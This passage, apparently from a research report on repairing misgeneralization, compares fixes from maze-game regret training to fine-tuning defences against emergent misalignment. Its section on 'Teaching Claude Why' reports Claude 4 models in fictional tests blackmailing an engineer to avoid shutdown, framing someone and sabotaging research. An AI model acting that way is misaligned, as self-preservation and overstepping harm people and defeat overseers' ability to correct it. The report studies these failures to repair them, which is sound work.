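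Filtering removes examples that support the wrong rule. It works best when those examples are easy to identify and the rest of the data point to the intended rule. Tice and colleagues found that filtering helped less than adding documents about well-behaved AI. It can also make matters worse, as it did when Paulo and colleagues removed the least influential examples of bad career advice. If every example fits both rules, filtering can't remove support for only the wrong one.

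### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

All of these repairs are easier if the developer knows which examples are distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that looks for them automatically. They proved that ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, can leave the wrong goal in place when distinguishing levels are rare. If 1% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of the average reward, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average can produce this agent.

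Their alternative uses regret, the reward that a policy misses compared with the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is expected total reward, π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax expected regret chooses the policy with the lowest regret against an adversary, which picks the mix of levels where that policy has the most regret. How rarely a level appears in the original mix no longer matters. Against the agent that always runs to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the average regret could rise from 0.01 to 1.

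The guarantee holds because a policy that can see the whole level could act perfectly in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. This bound does not depend on the share α. If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable and the bound is weaker.

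Regret also works better than worst-case reward. Suppose a wall surrounds the cheese in one maze. Every policy earns nothing there, so an adversary that minimized reward could keep choosing this maze, and the agent would learn nothing from it. But regret in this maze is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

#### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, which served as the proxy. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to pursue keys as a goal in itself would waste time collecting spare ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then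 tested every agent only on distinguishing levels.

They compared three ways of choosing the training levels:

- Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws levels at random from the fixed mix.
- Prioritized level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that have high regret.

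Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner game and the key game, and about 1% in the dish game. Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other games.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, ACCEL worked in all three games even with 1 distinguishing level in 100,000. Its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one in these runs, so it had to find the few that existed and make more like them. In a further experiment where edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could avoid misgeneralization even when the original mix had none.

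Regret can be calculated exactly in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. A more practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level minus its current average. Suppose the agent could open three chests but has only ever opened one. The estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is two chests' worth of reward, so the estimate gives the adversary no incentive to choose that level. Something like this seems to have happened in the key game, where an agent rarely does well on a distinguishing level by chance. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than ordinary training.

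Minimax regret training shows that the two kinds of repair are hard to separate. It changes the objective, which is part of the learner, but it works by changing how often the agent trains on each level. The developer doesn't need to know the proxy goal, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the developer can train on levels that distinguish it from the intended goal once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Both assumptions are reasonable for a maze, where a program can move the cheese and check whether the agent reached it. They are much harder to satisfy for a language model in an unusual ethical situation, where the reward often comes from another model that may be wrong about the same case.

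### Retraining the last layer

When a network has already learned the intended cue but gives it little weight in its output, the repair can take less compute. In last-layer retraining, the developer freezes every layer except the output layer, then refits that layer's weights on data where the spurious cue no longer predicts the label. This changes both the data and the learner, because it uses a new dataset and limits which weights can change.

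In Vasudeva and colleagues' car and truck experiment, this method greatly improved even the SGD network, which had almost always failed on its worst group. It would probably also work for Dragutinović and colleagues' digit networks, whose last hidden layer contained both cues.

It can't recover a cue that the network never learned. Zhang and Liu's networks, for example, needed a change during training. A developer can check in advance whether a simple classifier fitted to h(x) can recover the intended cue.

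### Defences applied during fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared repairs to data and learner on the same fault. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They first tested four defences and then added a fifth, the "evil" system prompt:

- A KL penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions on the fine-tuning data.
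- A feature-distance penalty discourages changes in the model's activations.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, h + αe, and removes it afterwards. The idea is that the weights don't have to move towards evil to fit the harmful data, because the added direction already supplies it.
- An "evil" system prompt, also called inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant. The aim is the same as in steering.
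- Interleaving mixes in good answers to harmless requests, here an extra 5%.

Under the convention used here, the two penalties and steering change the learner, while the system prompt and the extra answers change the data.

For interleaving, Kaczér and colleagues chose the answers either at random or with a score,

s = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε),

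where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with an aligned loss of 1.0 and a misaligned loss of 1.5 scores about 0.5. The misaligned models came from other harmful datasets, so the score did not require advance knowledge of the data it had to defend against. High-scoring answers work as distinguishing examples, because a good assistant would probably write them and a malicious one probably wouldn't. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

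They also measured the drawbacks on harmless tasks. In one task, symbols such as + and × swapped meanings, so the model had to abandon the arithmetic it had learned. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model to solve ordinary maths problems. The table averages the misalignment results over the four harmful datasets and the symbol results over the three versions with swapped meanings.

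| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Correct with swapped symbols | Correct in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| "Evil" system prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
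| Random good answers | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected good answers | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | not tested |

Steering, which changes the learner, and selected answers, which change the data, both prevented almost all the broad misalignment. The side effects differed much more. The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols. Steering lowered maths accuracy to 38.3%, well below the 66.3% scored before any training. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which steering with an "evil" direction may have made worse.

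These drawbacks depend on the task. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the KL penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%, and steering raised it to 48.8%. So the penalty does not prevent all new learning, and it may hinder learning mainly when a task contradicts what the model already knows.

Kaczér and colleagues treat a drop in misaligned answers within the trained subject as a drawback, because a company that sells fine-tuning wants its customers' tasks to work. A developer who never wanted the bad advice would see the drop as a benefit. Soligo and colleagues' KL penalty left the narrow task largely intact, probably because they measured changes in the model on questions from other subjects. Kaczér and colleagues measured changes on the fine-tuning data, so their penalty directly discouraged the model from learning the narrow task.

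The two studies also had different results from mixing in good data. Soligo and colleagues found that good advice from other subjects did not prevent broad misalignment even when it made up five-sixths of the dataset, whereas in this study an extra 5% of random good answers prevented most of it. These answers covered a wide range of ordinary requests, which may have helped, but neither study tests that explanation. Most of the figures in the table come from single runs, so small differences between defences could be noise, though the maths results are averages over three seeds.

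### Whether the repair carries over

A low failure rate on the test that revealed a fault can be misleading if developers trained the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime, or blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown.

The researchers considered three possible causes. First, the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour. Second, other training might have generalized badly. Third, safety training might have left a gap, because it consisted mostly of chats and almost never gave the model tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model would then fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

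The researchers concluded that the gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a different name, as if safety training had tied its good behaviour to the character Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories did not target the situations in the tests. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, though a model without this extra training also improved during that stage.

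This makes the gap a plausible cause but doesn't fully rule out the others. Good stories might reduce misbehaviour whatever caused it, just as new levels can correct an agent whatever made it run to the right. That experiment's reinforcement learning also used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training for other skills.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several repairs on Sonnet 4, using its average rate of misbehaviour in the three kinds of fictional test.

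| Training data added | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, AI acts well and explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first repair used about 10,000 cases much like the test, and the AI behaved well in all of them, but this removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Selecting cases with the preference model, which scores answers during training, worked even less well. The researchers think its scores were unreliable for this kind of situation. The assumption of a correct reward can fail in this way for language models.

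Training on test-like cases did not improve results on separate automated audits, which test for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. The advice data looks much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. This data matched the best test-like data with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens and produced the best overall score on an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar pattern. It was trained on test-like cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the more general methods.

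The quality of the answers seems to have mattered most. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the starting rate, so the data can't have worked just because they were about ethical dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action, though they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

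Varying irrelevant features also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their harmlessness training without changing the user's request. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model still improved faster on the fictional tests. This fits the idea that its good behaviour had depended on the format of an ordinary chat.

These successes have not solved the general problem. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also describes a growing need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Both accounts can be true, because an audit covers only some situations and a repair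 can pass it without working in others.

A developer may not always need to find the cause of a failure before repairing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for repairs by trial and error. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and tried to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. For ten failures, including deception and flattery, the best repairs carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer behavioural audits and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is good evidence that developers can search for a repair without diagnosing the cause when a failure already has reliable benchmarks. A newly discovered misgeneralization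 usually has none, and developers have to work out which cues the model confuses before they can write one.

### A diagnostic sequence

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic usually forms a hypothesis about the cause, tests it by experiment, looks for repairs that improve a held-out evaluation, and then applies them in a large training run. The steps below add the comparisons needed to separate data-driven causes from learner-driven ones. Before starting, the developer should write test inputs on which the intended and wrong rules give different outputs, and set aside a second group of tests that use different cues.

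1. Repeat the original run with new seeds. This can reveal whether the data left the choice of rule open, and the spread between runs shows how large an effect must be to stand out from noise.

2. Add distinguishing examples and keep the learner fixed. As a control, train other models with the same number of extra ordinary examples. It helps to try several shares, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, because a repair that fails at 1% may work at 10%. If the wrong-cue rate falls, the developer has found a data effect and a possible repair.

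3. Swap one part of the learner and keep the data fixed. The optimizer or a penalty in the loss is usually easier to swap than the architecture. Compare models that fit the training data equally well. At this stage, the developer can also check whether the last hidden layer already contains the intended cue.

4. Cross the two changes if the budget allows. The smallest version trains two learners on two datasets. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and each of the four combinations has n runs, the interaction has a standard error of 2s/√n. With s = 20 points and n = 10, this takes 40 runs and still leaves a standard error of about 13 points, so only a large interaction would be clear. Smaller models make the experiment cheaper, but their biases may differ from those of the model that needs the repair.

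5. Choose the repair by its effect, its price and what else it changes. Test it on harmless tasks, including some that require the model to depart from what it already knows. If the model will go through more training later, check that the repair survives it.

6. Retest on the cues that were set aside. For the coin agent, this might mean levels where the coin lies above the starting point, if the added levels only moved it left or right. For a language model, it means situations and formats that the repair data did not imitate. A developer who changes the repair after seeing these results has used them in its design, and needs new tests for the next version.
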